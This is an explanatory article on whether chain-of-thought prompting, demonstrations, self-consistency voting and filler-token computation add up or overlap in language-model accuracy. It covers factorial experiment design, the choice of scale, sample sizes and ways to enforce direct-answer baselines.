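# Do gains from extra inference-time computation add to those from chain-of-thought prompting?

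## What do chain of thought, extra demonstrations and repeated sampling each do?

Test-time compute, or inference-time computation, is the computation a language model performs when people use it, rather than during training. Using more of it can make an existing model more accurate. Users can have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, called a chain of thought. They can add solved examples to the prompt, the text the model receives. They can also run the model many times on the same question and take the most common answer. These techniques all raise accuracy on some tasks, but people often use them together, which makes it hard to tell whether the gains add up or overlap.

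### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) describes text generation as a loop in which the model produces one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The loop has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel in a single pass. In the second, called decoding, it produces one token per pass, and each pass has to wait for the token before it. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025), a paper on running these models efficiently, points out that prefill keeps the chips busy, while decoding leaves much of their capacity idle because each pass handles only one new token per request. A model therefore usually takes in a thousand tokens of prompt much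 faster than it writes a thousand tokens of answer.

This design also limits the work a model can do before it answers, because every token goes through the same fixed stack of layers. A model that answers immediately must do all its work on the question in its passes over the prompt. If it writes out intermediate results first, those tokens become input that later passes can use.

Greedy decoding and sampling are two common ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the output does not vary from run to run. Sampling draws a token at random, weighted by probability, so repeated runs of the same prompt can differ.

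### The techniques on one problem

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced its method with a short arithmetic problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? The correct answer is 9.

Direct answering means giving the final answer without writing out any reasoning first. In the example from Wei and colleagues, the prompt contained one demonstration, or solved example, which was a question about tennis balls followed by only the answer, 11. The model then answered a new question directly with 27. Demonstrations show the model what kind of task it faces and what an answer should look like, and it continues the pattern without being changed itself. The usual way of counting demonstrations comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented GPT-3.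 A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has several, typically 10 to 100 in that paper. The number can also be stated exactly, so an eight-shot prompt has eight demonstrations.

Wei and colleagues got a chain of thought by changing only the demonstration. They replaced the bare answer with a short solution: there are five balls at the start, two cans of three make six, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then solved the apples problem the same way, calculating that 23 − 20 = 3 apples remained after lunch and adding the 6 new ones to get 9. The researchers wrote eight such demonstrations by hand for most of their arithmetic experiments, choosing that number because the model's input was limited to 1,024 tokens.

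A model can produce a chain of thought without being shown an example. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the demonstrations and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step." For the apples problem, a model would then write much the same subtraction and addition in its own format. Because no demonstration had shown the model how to finish, the researchers called it a second time with the question, its reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the answer from what came next. On GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the method raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%.

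Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced greedy decoding with self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought for the same question and returns the most common final answer. Suppose five samples on the apples problem end in 9, 9, 3, 9 and 29. The 3 comes from stopping after lunch and the 29 from forgetting lunch. Self-consistency returns 9, which has three of the five votes. In a real example from the paper, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks for the distance between the stops. The greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, while two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, in different ways.

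The method assumes that correct chains agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do. It does not help when a model makes the same mistake most of the time, because that mistake then wins the vote. It also needs final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

### What each technique spends

Demonstrations add input tokens, which the model processes in parallel. A chain of thought adds output tokens, which the model must generate one at a time. Self-consistency samples several complete outputs, but these are independent and can run in parallel, so generating more of them need not take longer.

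The table uses rough token counts for a problem like the one above: 50 for the question, 5 for a bare answer, and 150 for a chain of thought including its answer. A demonstration is assumed to take 100 tokens with a worked solution and 55 with only the answer. The last column calculates cost from the prices on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

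| Technique | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, zero-shot | 50 | 5 | $0.75 |
| Direct answering, eight-shot | 490 | 5 | $5.15 |
| Chain of thought by instruction alone | 56 | 150 | $8.06 |
| Chain of thought, eight-shot | 850 | 150 | $16.00 |
| Self-consistency, eight-shot, 40 samples | 850 | 6,000 | $308.50 |

The last row assumes that the system reads the prompt once and reuses it for all 40 samples. If each sample is a separate request at full price, the model reads 34,000 tokens per question and the cost roughly doubles, to $640. The second call that Kojima and colleagues made would slightly raise the cost in the third row.

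Whether demonstrations or a chain of thought use more resources depends on the measure. Eight worked demonstrations contain more than five times as many tokens as the chain, and they take more arithmetic because every token goes through every layer. But they delay the answer less. They also cost about the same, $8.00 per thousand questions against $7.50 for the chain, because OpenAI charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same ratio, with input at $8 and output at $40. Demonstrations can cost even less when many requests share the same opening text, because OpenAI charges only $1 per million tokens for cached input.

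Drawing forty samples takes far more computation than anything else in the table. Wang and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their method and suggested starting with 5 or 10 samples, which usually bring most of the benefit. But a 150-token chain is short by current standards. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, a recent model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one problem, and OpenAI bills them as output. A single answer with 10,000 reasoning tokens is longer than the table's forty chains combined.

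### Why the gains are hard to tell apart

A chain of thought is itself extra computation. Wei and colleagues listed as one of its advantages that problems needing more steps get more tokens, and so more processing. When accuracy goes up, the cause could be the content of the written steps or the additional passes through the network, whatever the tokens contain.

The demonstrations may also account for some of the gain. Wei and colleagues gave the direct-answering prompt demonstrations too, so the number of examples does not explain the difference. But the chain-of-thought examples were longer, and they showed the model a method of solving such problems as well as a format for the answer. Because both conditions included demonstrations, the experiment could not show what a chain of thought achieves without them. Kojima and colleagues remarked that the original paper had not reported zero-shot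 results.

Their own experiment filled that gap by showing that a chain of thought can help a great deal without any examples. It left the question about computation open, because "Let's think step by step" also lengthens an answer from a few tokens to a hundred or more. In their main experiments on self-consistency, Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains from a prompt with several worked demonstrations and compared the result with one greedy chain. The vote therefore also had an advantage in computation, since it drew on about forty times as much written text as the single chain it beat.

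### Models that reason without being asked

Those experiments used models that normally answered in a few words when the prompt invited a short answer. That began to change in late 2024, when OpenAI released o1. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, credits o1 with popularizing reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published its training method. R1 attempted mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. It was rewarded for a correct final answer in the right format, but not directly for its reasoning. It still learned to explain its steps, backtrack and correct itself, because doing so led to more correct answers.

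Many models now have a reasoning mode, often with several effort levels, in which they write a long chain of thought before answering. Telling such a model to think step by step is largely redundant. The Decoder reported that OpenAI told users of its o-series models to avoid the phrase, and to start without examples and add them only as needed.

The bigger difficulty for research is that direct answers, the baseline for comparison, are becoming hard to obtain. GPT-6 Astra offers effort levels from low to max and no way to switch reasoning off. Some smaller models still allow it. OpenAI lists the setting "none" for GPT-6.1 Terra, though not for GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* page, users can turn reasoning off in Claude Sonnet 5 but not in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2's migration guide warns that asking for a direct answer in the prompt did not stop the model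 from reasoning at medium effort or above. Users also cannot get around this by writing the opening words of the model's reply.

Models may still write out their reasoning when the mode is switched off. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) notes that developers now train models on so many worked solutions that the models write out their steps unasked. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to show no working under any circumstances. The models still gave answers of more than 16 tokens about a third of the time. Not all of that text was reasoning, but more than half of the long mathematics answers they examined contained at least one real step toward the solution.

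The way researchers obtain direct answers has a large effect on how much a chain of thought appears to help. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics with its reasoning mode off. When they only instructed the model to give the answer alone, adding a chain of thought gained 2.7 percentage points. When they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens, the gain was 16.0 points. In the first comparison, the supposedly direct answers already contained much of the reasoning being tested. A small gain on a recent model may therefore mean that the model was reasoning in both conditions, rather than that reasoning doesn't help.

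### How the gains could combine

When two of these techniques are used together, their gains may add up, because each corrects mistakes that the other doesn't. For example, demonstrations might correct a misunderstanding of what the question requires, while a chain of thought prevents arithmetic errors.

The gains may also overlap. If a single chain already gets the apples problem right, a vote over forty chains uses more computation but cannot improve the answer. Overlap can be partial, in which case the second technique still helps, but less than it would have on its own.

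One technique may depend on another. Voting over repeated samples can change the outcome only if the sampled answers differ, so it might do little for direct answers and a lot for chains of thought, which leave more room for variation. Likewise, demonstrations might help mainly by teaching the model how to lay out its reasoning. Checking for such dependence requires testing each technique both alone and in combination, and the results may differ between tasks and between older and newer models.

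## How can one test whether two gains add up or overlap?

The standard test is a two-by-two factorial design, an experiment with four conditions, or cells: neither technique, each one alone, and both together. Everything else stays the same, including the questions, the scoring and the limit on answer length.

The example below uses invented results for two techniques. One is chain-of-thought prompting, and the other is extra computation without written reasoning, such as repeating the question in the prompt.

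| | Without extra computation | With extra computation | Gain from extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 40% | 48% | 8 points |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 86% | 6 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two gains in the last column:

interaction = (both − first alone) − (second alone − neither)

With chain of thought as the first technique, this gives (86 − 80) − (48 − 40) = −2 percentage points. Reversing the order gives the same result, because chain of thought adds 40 points without extra computation and 38 points with it.

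An interaction of zero means that the gains add up, so the two techniques together would have reached 88%. A negative value means that the gains overlap. In this example, the overlap would be complete at −8, where extra computation adds nothing to chain-of-thought accuracy, and below −8 extra computation would lower that accuracy. A positive value means that each technique raises accuracy more when the other is in use. If extra computation did nothing for direct answers but raised chain-of-thought accuracy from 80% to 86%, the interaction would be +6, and the gain would depend entirely on the chain of thought. All of these outcomes are plausible for prompts. *TCARD* (2026), a paper on designing such experiments, notes that adding one prompting technique can strengthen, weaken or cancel the effect of another.

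### Why the test needs all four cells

Many ablations start from the full system and remove one part at a time. Here that would give 86% for the full system, 80% without extra computation and 48% without a chain of thought. These figures measure what each technique contributes when the other is present, but they can't show whether the gains overlap, because the accuracy with neither technique is missing. If that accuracy were 42%, the gains would add up exactly. At 45% the interaction would be +3 points, and at 30% it would be −12 points.

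Other studies start with direct answers, add a chain of thought, and then add another technique. This leaves out the cell where the last technique is applied to direct answers. A gain of 6 points at the final step shows that extra computation helps a model that already reasons in writing, but the same technique might have added 2 points to direct answers, or 20. The main self-consistency experiments by Wang and colleagues left out this cell, because they did not include a vote over direct answers.

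Each further technique doubles the number of cells, so dividing the credit among three or more takes additional methods.

### The verdict can depend on the scale

Percentage points are not the only way to measure a gain. One alternative is the share of headroom that a technique captures, where headroom is the accuracy still to be gained:

share of headroom = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / (1 − old accuracy)

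Extra computation raises the score for direct answers by 8 of a possible 60 points (13%), and the score for chain-of-thought answers by 6 of a possible 20 (30%).

Another option is to measure gains in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the accuracy. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 40% to 48% raises the log-odds by 0.33, and going from 80% to 86% raises them by 0.43, so the interaction is about +0.10.

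| Scale | Gain for direct answers | Gain for chain of thought | Accuracy of both if there were no interaction | Verdict at 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 8 | 6 | 88.0% | The gains overlap |
| Log-odds | 0.33 | 0.43 | 84.7% | Each technique helps the other |
| Share of headroom | 13% | 30% | 82.7% | Each technique helps the other |

All three calculations are correct. They disagree because "adding up" means something different on each scale, and the observed 86% lies between the predictions.

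Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate it with a 100 km drive. Speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes for a driver going 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes for one going 60. The researchers call an interaction removable if it disappears under some change of scale that keeps all values in the same order.

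Rescaling accuracy can't remove an interaction in which an effect changes direction. Suppose extra computation raised direct-answer accuracy from 40% to 48% but lowered chain-of-thought accuracy from 80% to 76%. The interaction would be negative on every scale that keeps higher accuracies above lower ones, because no such scale can turn a loss into a gain. Geneticists face the same issue when they test whether a gene's effect depends on the environment. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* shows that, with enough data, any nonlinear rescaling of additive effects will produce interactions, while an effect that changes sign will still do so after rescaling.

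The right scale depends on the question. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) illustrate this with simulated data from a company that offers mentoring to keep its employees. Mentoring cuts the share who quit from 46.0% to 32.1% among people working on site, and from 4.5% to 1.1% among people working remotely. The drop in percentage points is much larger on site (13.9 against 3.4), but the relative drop is larger among remote workers (76% against 30%). If the company wants to prevent as many resignations as possible, it should compare percentage points and mentor the people on site.

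Likewise, someone deciding whether extra computation for a language model is worth its price should measure the gain in percentage points, because these convert directly into a number of correct answers. Per 1,000 questions, the extra computation yields 80 more correct answers without a chain of thought and 60 more with one.

Headroom is the better scale when the question is how many of the remaining mistakes a technique removes, or when one condition starts much closer to 100% than the other. Ignoring headroom can mislead. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) withdrew a claim of a threefold difference between two gains, which vanished after adjusting for headroom. A headroom interaction of zero means that a technique removes the same share of mistakes whether or not the other is in use. But the formula assumes that a model could get every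 question right. If 5% of a benchmark's answer key were wrong, a model at 80% would have only 15 points left to gain, and a gain of 6 points would be 40% of its headroom instead of 30%.

Log-odds suit questions about an underlying ability that accuracy measures imperfectly, since a model that already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve its score. This scale assumes a particular S-shaped link between ability and accuracy, and four accuracy figures are not enough to confirm it. Researchers who test whether two drugs strengthen each other face a similar choice, because cell survival also runs from 0% to 100%. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for such data, and reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. For language models, publishing the accuracy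 of all four cells lets readers do the calculation on any scale.

### Why interactions need many questions

A benchmark uses only some of the questions it could have included, and a different selection would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary for this reason. For an accuracy p measured on n questions, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*).

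When two results come from separate sets of questions, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. (The variance is the square of the standard error.) With 1,000 questions in each cell of the example, the gain from extra computation for direct answers has a standard error of

√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 1,000] = 0.022, or 2.2 points.

The interaction involves all four cells, so its standard error is larger:

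√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.48 × 0.52 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.86 × 0.14) / 1,000] = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

The 8-point gain is clearly distinguishable from zero, but the interaction of −2 is not. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7.4 to +3.4, so the gains could overlap almost completely, or the techniques could help each other.

Reducing the standard error of the interaction to 1 point would take about 7,700 questions per cell. Even then, the experiment would detect a true interaction of −2 points only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, a common target, would take about 15,000 questions per cell.

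Few benchmarks are that large. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) used the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 questions) and MATH (5,000 competition problems). At the accuracies in the example, separate question sets of those sizes would give standard errors of 2.4 and 1.2 points. Each experiment used a single random seed, and the paper reported no measure of statistical error, so readers can't tell which of its smaller differences are reliable.

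The statistician Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives a rule of thumb for how much more data an interaction requires than a main effect. A technique's main effect is its average gain across both settings of the other technique, which is 7 points in the invented example. With equal numbers of observations in each cell, the interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect. If the interaction is also half as large, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so raising that ratio to match the main effect's takes 16 times as much data. In the invented example, the interaction is even smaller relative to the main effect, and the same calculation gives a factor of 49.

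The required sample size also depends on the kind of interaction. The research-methods blog Data Colada describes a two-group experiment with 100 participants, followed by a four-group study of whether a second factor reduces the effect. If that factor reduces the effect by 70%, the four-group study needs 800 participants. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* distinguishes 12 types of interaction, based partly on whether the second factor weakens, removes or reverses an effect, and recommends sample sizes.

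The choice of scale also affects statistical significance. With 1,000 separate questions per cell, the example's interaction is not significantly different from zero in points or in log-odds. On the headroom scale, the difference between 13% and 30% has an approximate 95% interval of 1 to 32 points, which just excludes zero. A researcher who picked the scale after seeing the results could decide whether to report a significant interaction, so it's best to choose the scale in advance.

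### Asking the same questions in every cell

The calculations above assume that each of the four conditions uses different questions. Usually a researcher can give all four the same questions and compare the results question by question. Some questions are easier than others under every condition, and this paired analysis cancels out much of that variation, which makes the test much more sensitive.

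Suppose extra computation corrects 120 of the 1,000 direct answers and makes 40 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 80. With a chain of thought, it corrects 90 answers and makes 30 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 60. These counts give the same accuracies as before. If the changes in one setting are unrelated to those in the other, the standard error of the interaction falls from 2.8 points to 1.6. Reaching a standard error of 1 point now takes about 2,700 questions instead of 7,700.

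McNemar's test applies this idea to two conditions. It leaves out questions answered correctly under both conditions or neither, and checks whether the rest are split more unevenly than chance would explain. For direct answers, it would compare the 120 answers that extra computation corrected with the 40 it made wrong. This tests whether extra computation helps direct answers, but not whether its effect changes with chain-of-thought prompting.

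To test the interaction, a researcher can score each answer as 1 or 0 and calculate the following for every question:

d = both − first alone − second alone + neither

The average of d is the interaction, and the spread of d gives the interaction's standard error. For log-odds or headroom, where the formula is less simple, a bootstrap estimates the uncertainty. Each round draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, keeps the four results for each question together, and recalculates the interaction. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the values form a 95% confidence interval.

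Sampled answers vary from run to run, which adds to the noise from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this added noise is usually the larger of the two when models are compared on the same questions. Averaging the scores of several answers per question reduces it. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has only 164 questions, and at 50% accuracy two models must typically differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Either pairing scores by question or averaging lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

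Averaging scores is different from taking a vote. If a model answers a question correctly in six of ten attempts, its average score is 0.6, which estimates the accuracy of a single answer. A vote over the ten attempts would probably return the correct answer and score 1. Voting is one of the techniques under test, so using it to reduce noise would change the accuracy the experiment is trying to measure.

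Repeated answers to a question don't count as additional questions. Ten answers to each of 100 questions carry less information than one answer to each of 1,000, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The same is true of translations or rewordings of a question. Miller recalculated the standard errors of three benchmarks with related questions, and for one of them the correct figure was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A bootstrap should resample whole questions with all their rewordings, as the 2026 paper's method does.

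### Significant in one setting but not in the other

A test for overlap compares a technique's gain with a chain of thought to its gain without one. A common mistake is to test each gain separately and infer overlap if only one is significant. Suppose a technique adds 5 points for direct answers and 3 points with a chain of thought, each with a standard error of 2. Only the 5-point gain is significant at the 5% level, but the gains differ by 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is well within the range of chance. This mistake may be one reason why so many underpowered studies appear to find interactions, according to Data Colada.

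Counting significant results has the same weakness. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models the entire prompt twice. When they asked the models not to reason, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. When they asked the models to think step by step, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 5 of 28 tests, significantly reduced it in 1 and made no significant difference in 22.

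These counts suggest that the gains overlap. The researchers plausibly explain this by noting that a chain of thought often already begins by repeating parts of the question. But a real gain may not show up as a statistically significant difference. Models may also have had less room to improve when they reasoned in writing, and the step-by-step tests covered fewer benchmarks. A proper test would take the benchmarks common to both settings, subtract one gain from the other for each model, and report a confidence interval for the difference.

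Running many tests also produces false positives. Leviathan and colleagues counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, so about three of their 28 tests would have qualified by chance even if repetition had no effect. To correct for this, *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, adjusts for every comparison made, including those a researcher might otherwise leave out of the report.

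### When the direct answers contain reasoning

The factorial design assumes that the techniques really are off in the cells labeled "off". Recent models often reason without being asked to, which breaks this assumption. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons of direct answers with chain of thought or a similar technique, and found that only four limited what the model could write in the direct condition.

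In the invented example, suppose the model writes out its reasoning on half the questions in the direct cells, and is then as accurate as with a requested chain of thought. Measured accuracy rises from 40% to 60% in the "neither" cell and from 48% to 67% in the cell with only extra computation. The apparent gain from a chain of thought falls from 40 points to 20, and the interaction shrinks from −2 to −1.

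The distortion is worse if the second technique changes how often the model reasons. Suppose extra computation stopped the unrequested reasoning entirely. Accuracy would then fall from 60% in the "neither" cell to 48% with extra computation alone, an apparent loss of 12 points. Extra computation would still add 6 points with a chain of thought, so the interaction would be +18 points. The two techniques would seem to help each other greatly, although their real effects had not changed.

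Ariel and colleagues found something similar when they tested demonstrations that contained only questions and final answers. On GSM8K, five such demonstrations lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on average when the prompt only requested a direct answer. When the researchers forced a direct answer by starting it and cutting it short, the same demonstrations raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The apparent harm came largely from teaching the models to answer briefly, which suppressed reasoning they had been writing out despite the request for a direct answer. Under that request, the demonstrations reduced the share of answers longer than 16 tokens from 43.7% to 4.0%.

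Scoring can produce false gains as well. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks, the same five demonstrations seemed to raise accuracy by 21.7 points in the requested condition. Most of this gain came from teaching the models to put their answers in the required format. When the researchers also accepted correct answers in other formats, the gain fell to 1.4 points.

This problem affects claims that chain-of-thought prompting no longer works. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tested "Let's think step by step" on 750 hand-checked questions and found an average improvement of 0%. Their baseline let the models write freely before the final answer. GPT-4o's answers averaged 531 characters in the baseline and 931 when it was told to reason, so it was probably reasoning in both conditions. This may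 not explain the whole result, since the researchers also found no significant gain for GPT-3.5, which often did not reason unless told to.

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a 2025 Wharton School study by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, compared step-by-step prompting with two baselines: asking for the answer alone, and posing the question with no further instruction. It tested models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 25 times per condition. Compared with asking for the answer alone, step-by-step prompting gained 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a statistically insignificant 4.4 for GPT-4o mini. Models with built-in reasoning changed little, with o3-mini and o4-mini gaining about 3 points each and Gemini 2.5 Flash losing 3.3.

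Compared with asking the question alone, adding the instruction had little effect on models that already reasoned by default. The study is therefore good evidence about whether users should still add the phrase. It is weaker evidence about the value of written reasoning itself, because even its stricter baseline only requested a direct answer, and the models with built-in reasoning could still reason before replying.

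The 25 repetitions made the study's averages more stable but could not make up for the small number of questions. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that asking each one ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, 25 repetitions would lower it only to about 7, so gains of 3 points on this benchmark may not carry over to other questions of the same kind.

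### How to enforce a direct answer

Turning off a model's reasoning mode is not enough to stop it from writing out its reasoning. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out at least one step of reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to the open-ended questions, which came from mathematics benchmarks.

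Telling a model not to reason suppresses visible reasoning more on some questions than on others. When the researchers told models to answer "directly without any reasoning", the share of responses with visible reasoning fell from 46% to 5% on multiple-choice questions, but only from nearly 100% to 62% on open-ended ones. Even on the same problems, the format made a difference. Qwen3-32B gave only an answer 62.5% of the time when it had to judge a proposed answer as right or wrong, 10.5% of the time when it had multiple-choice options, and never when it had to produce the answer itself.

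A more reliable method is to write the start of the answer for the model, so that it should give the answer itself next. This can still fail without a length limit. Lei and colleagues found that some models reasoned inside the answer box, or gave an answer, explained it and then changed it. They scored the first boxed answer and ignored later corrections. On two of their benchmarks, Ariel and colleagues kept their 16-token limit and also stopped the model as soon as it closed the box.

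For multiple-choice questions, the researcher can restrict the output to the permitted options, or skip text generation and read the probability the model assigns to each option. Miller recommends using these probabilities where possible because doing so also removes the noise from sampling. Neither approach works for open-ended problems, and many commercial models don't offer the necessary access.

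Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply can change more than the amount of reasoning. In the four models for which Lei and colleagues could do this, it lowered accuracy on open-ended questions from 84% to 33%. Much of that drop probably reflects the missing reasoning, but some may come from the unfamiliar way of answering. Forcing an answer can also raise accuracy. Ariel and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 36.2% on competition mathematics when they asked for a direct answer and 50.7% when they started the answer for it. Reasoning can't explain that difference, because the model rarely wrote any working when asked for a direct answer.

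The right baseline therefore depends on the purpose. A forced answer is usually better for measuring what written reasoning contributes, while a requested short answer is the relevant baseline for deciding whether a product that currently requests short answers should switch to a chain of thought. In both cases, Ariel and colleagues recommend reporting how often direct answers exceed the length limit. Measuring this share requires no answer key, and on mathematics it also gives a rough correction. If a fraction w of the requested answers exceeds the limit, the gain over requested answers should be about (1 − w) times the gain over forced ones. The correction failed on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose answers are often long names, because length there is a poor indicator of reasoning.

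### Which questions each technique fixes

The same four accuracies can arise in very different ways. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, both columns below give accuracies of 40%, 48%, 80% and 86%, assuming for simplicity that no technique ever turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

| Questions | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in every cell | 400 | 400 |
| Fixed by either technique alone | 80 | 20 |
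| Fixed only by a chain of thought | 320 | 380 |
| Fixed only by extra computation | 0 | 60 |
| Fixed only by both together | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong in every cell | 140 | 140 |

In case A, a chain of thought fixes every question that extra computation can fix on its own, but another 60 questions need both techniques. In case B, no question needs both, and extra computation mostly fixes questions that a chain of thought misses. The interaction is −2 points in both cases because it depends only on the number of questions that either technique could fix on its own minus the number that need both. That difference is 20 in 1,000 in each case (80 − 60 in case A and 20 − 0 in case B).

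In case B, a system that could reliably recognize correct answers could match the combination's accuracy by running each technique separately. In case A, it would still miss the 60 questions that need both techniques at once.

When answers are sampled, the answer to a question in such a table can change from wrong to right by luck. Asking each question several times under each condition gives an estimate of how often the model solves it, which is more informative than a single success or failure.

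Sorting questions by type can also show which questions a technique helps with. *To CoT or not to CoT* compared direct answers with a chain of thought on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy was almost identical unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, a sign of symbolic work such as algebra. On an exam like this, the overall interaction could be near zero because a chain of thought helps little on most questions, even if the two techniques overlap heavily on the mathematical ones.

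## Can extra computation without written reasoning replace chain of thought, or add to it?

A chain of thought gives a model both useful intermediate results and more tokens to process. Researchers can separate these effects by placing filler tokens (text without information, such as dots or counting) between the question and the answer. If filler raised accuracy as much as reasoning does, the content of the written steps would not matter.

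### Early tests with dots

Wei and colleagues tested this in their 2022 paper by rewriting their demonstrations in three ways. The first version put one dot before the answer for each character of the equation that solves the problem, so that longer problems got more computation. The second put only the equation before the answer. The third kept the full reasoning but moved it after the answer. In each case the model followed the pattern of the demonstrations.

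The table shows the accuracy (%) of LaMDA 137B, a Google model. SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS are sets of mathematical word problems, like GSM8K. In one of the last two tasks, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name. In the other, it works out whether a coin is still heads up after each of several people either flips it or doesn't.

| What the model writes | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin flips |
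|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

Having the model write dots before answering worked about as well as having it write nothing, so a few extra tokens could not explain the gain from reasoning. The result for reasoning after the answer rules out another explanation, that worked solutions in the prompt work mainly by helping the model recall relevant knowledge. In that condition, the model saw the same solutions but had to answer before writing its own.

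Prompting for only an equation came much closer to full reasoning on the easier benchmarks. It gave 78% of the gain from chain of thought on SVAMP, 89% on ASDiv and 47% on MAWPS, but none on GSM8K, where the hard part is turning the text into an equation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table tennis game and 25% more in the next 20. Asked for only an equation, the model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which confuses minutes with points and gets the arithmetic wrong. With a chain of thought, it worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5, then added 4 and 5 to get 9.

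The test with dots was weak, though, because the dots provided much less extra computation than the reasoning they replaced. An equation for a simple word problem has perhaps ten or fifteen characters, while even a short chain of thought has 30 tokens or more.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, removed that weakness. They had a 175-billion-parameter chat model write 100 chains of thought for each question, then replaced the reasoning with ellipses, up to the length of the longest chain. This filler did not raise accuracy on any of eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and accuracy fell slightly on some. However, real reasoning had changed accuracy by less than 5 points on seven of the eight, so there was little gain for filler to reproduce. The most informative benchmark is AQuA, a set of algebra problems on which reasoning raised accuracy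 from 28% to 43% but filler did not raise it at all.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks, two other models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, also did no better with filler than when answering immediately.

### Why dots and reasoning are different kinds of computation

These models are transformers, which pass every token through the same stack of layers. In each layer, the computation for a token can use only results from lower layers, for that token and the ones before it, so information moves only up the stack.

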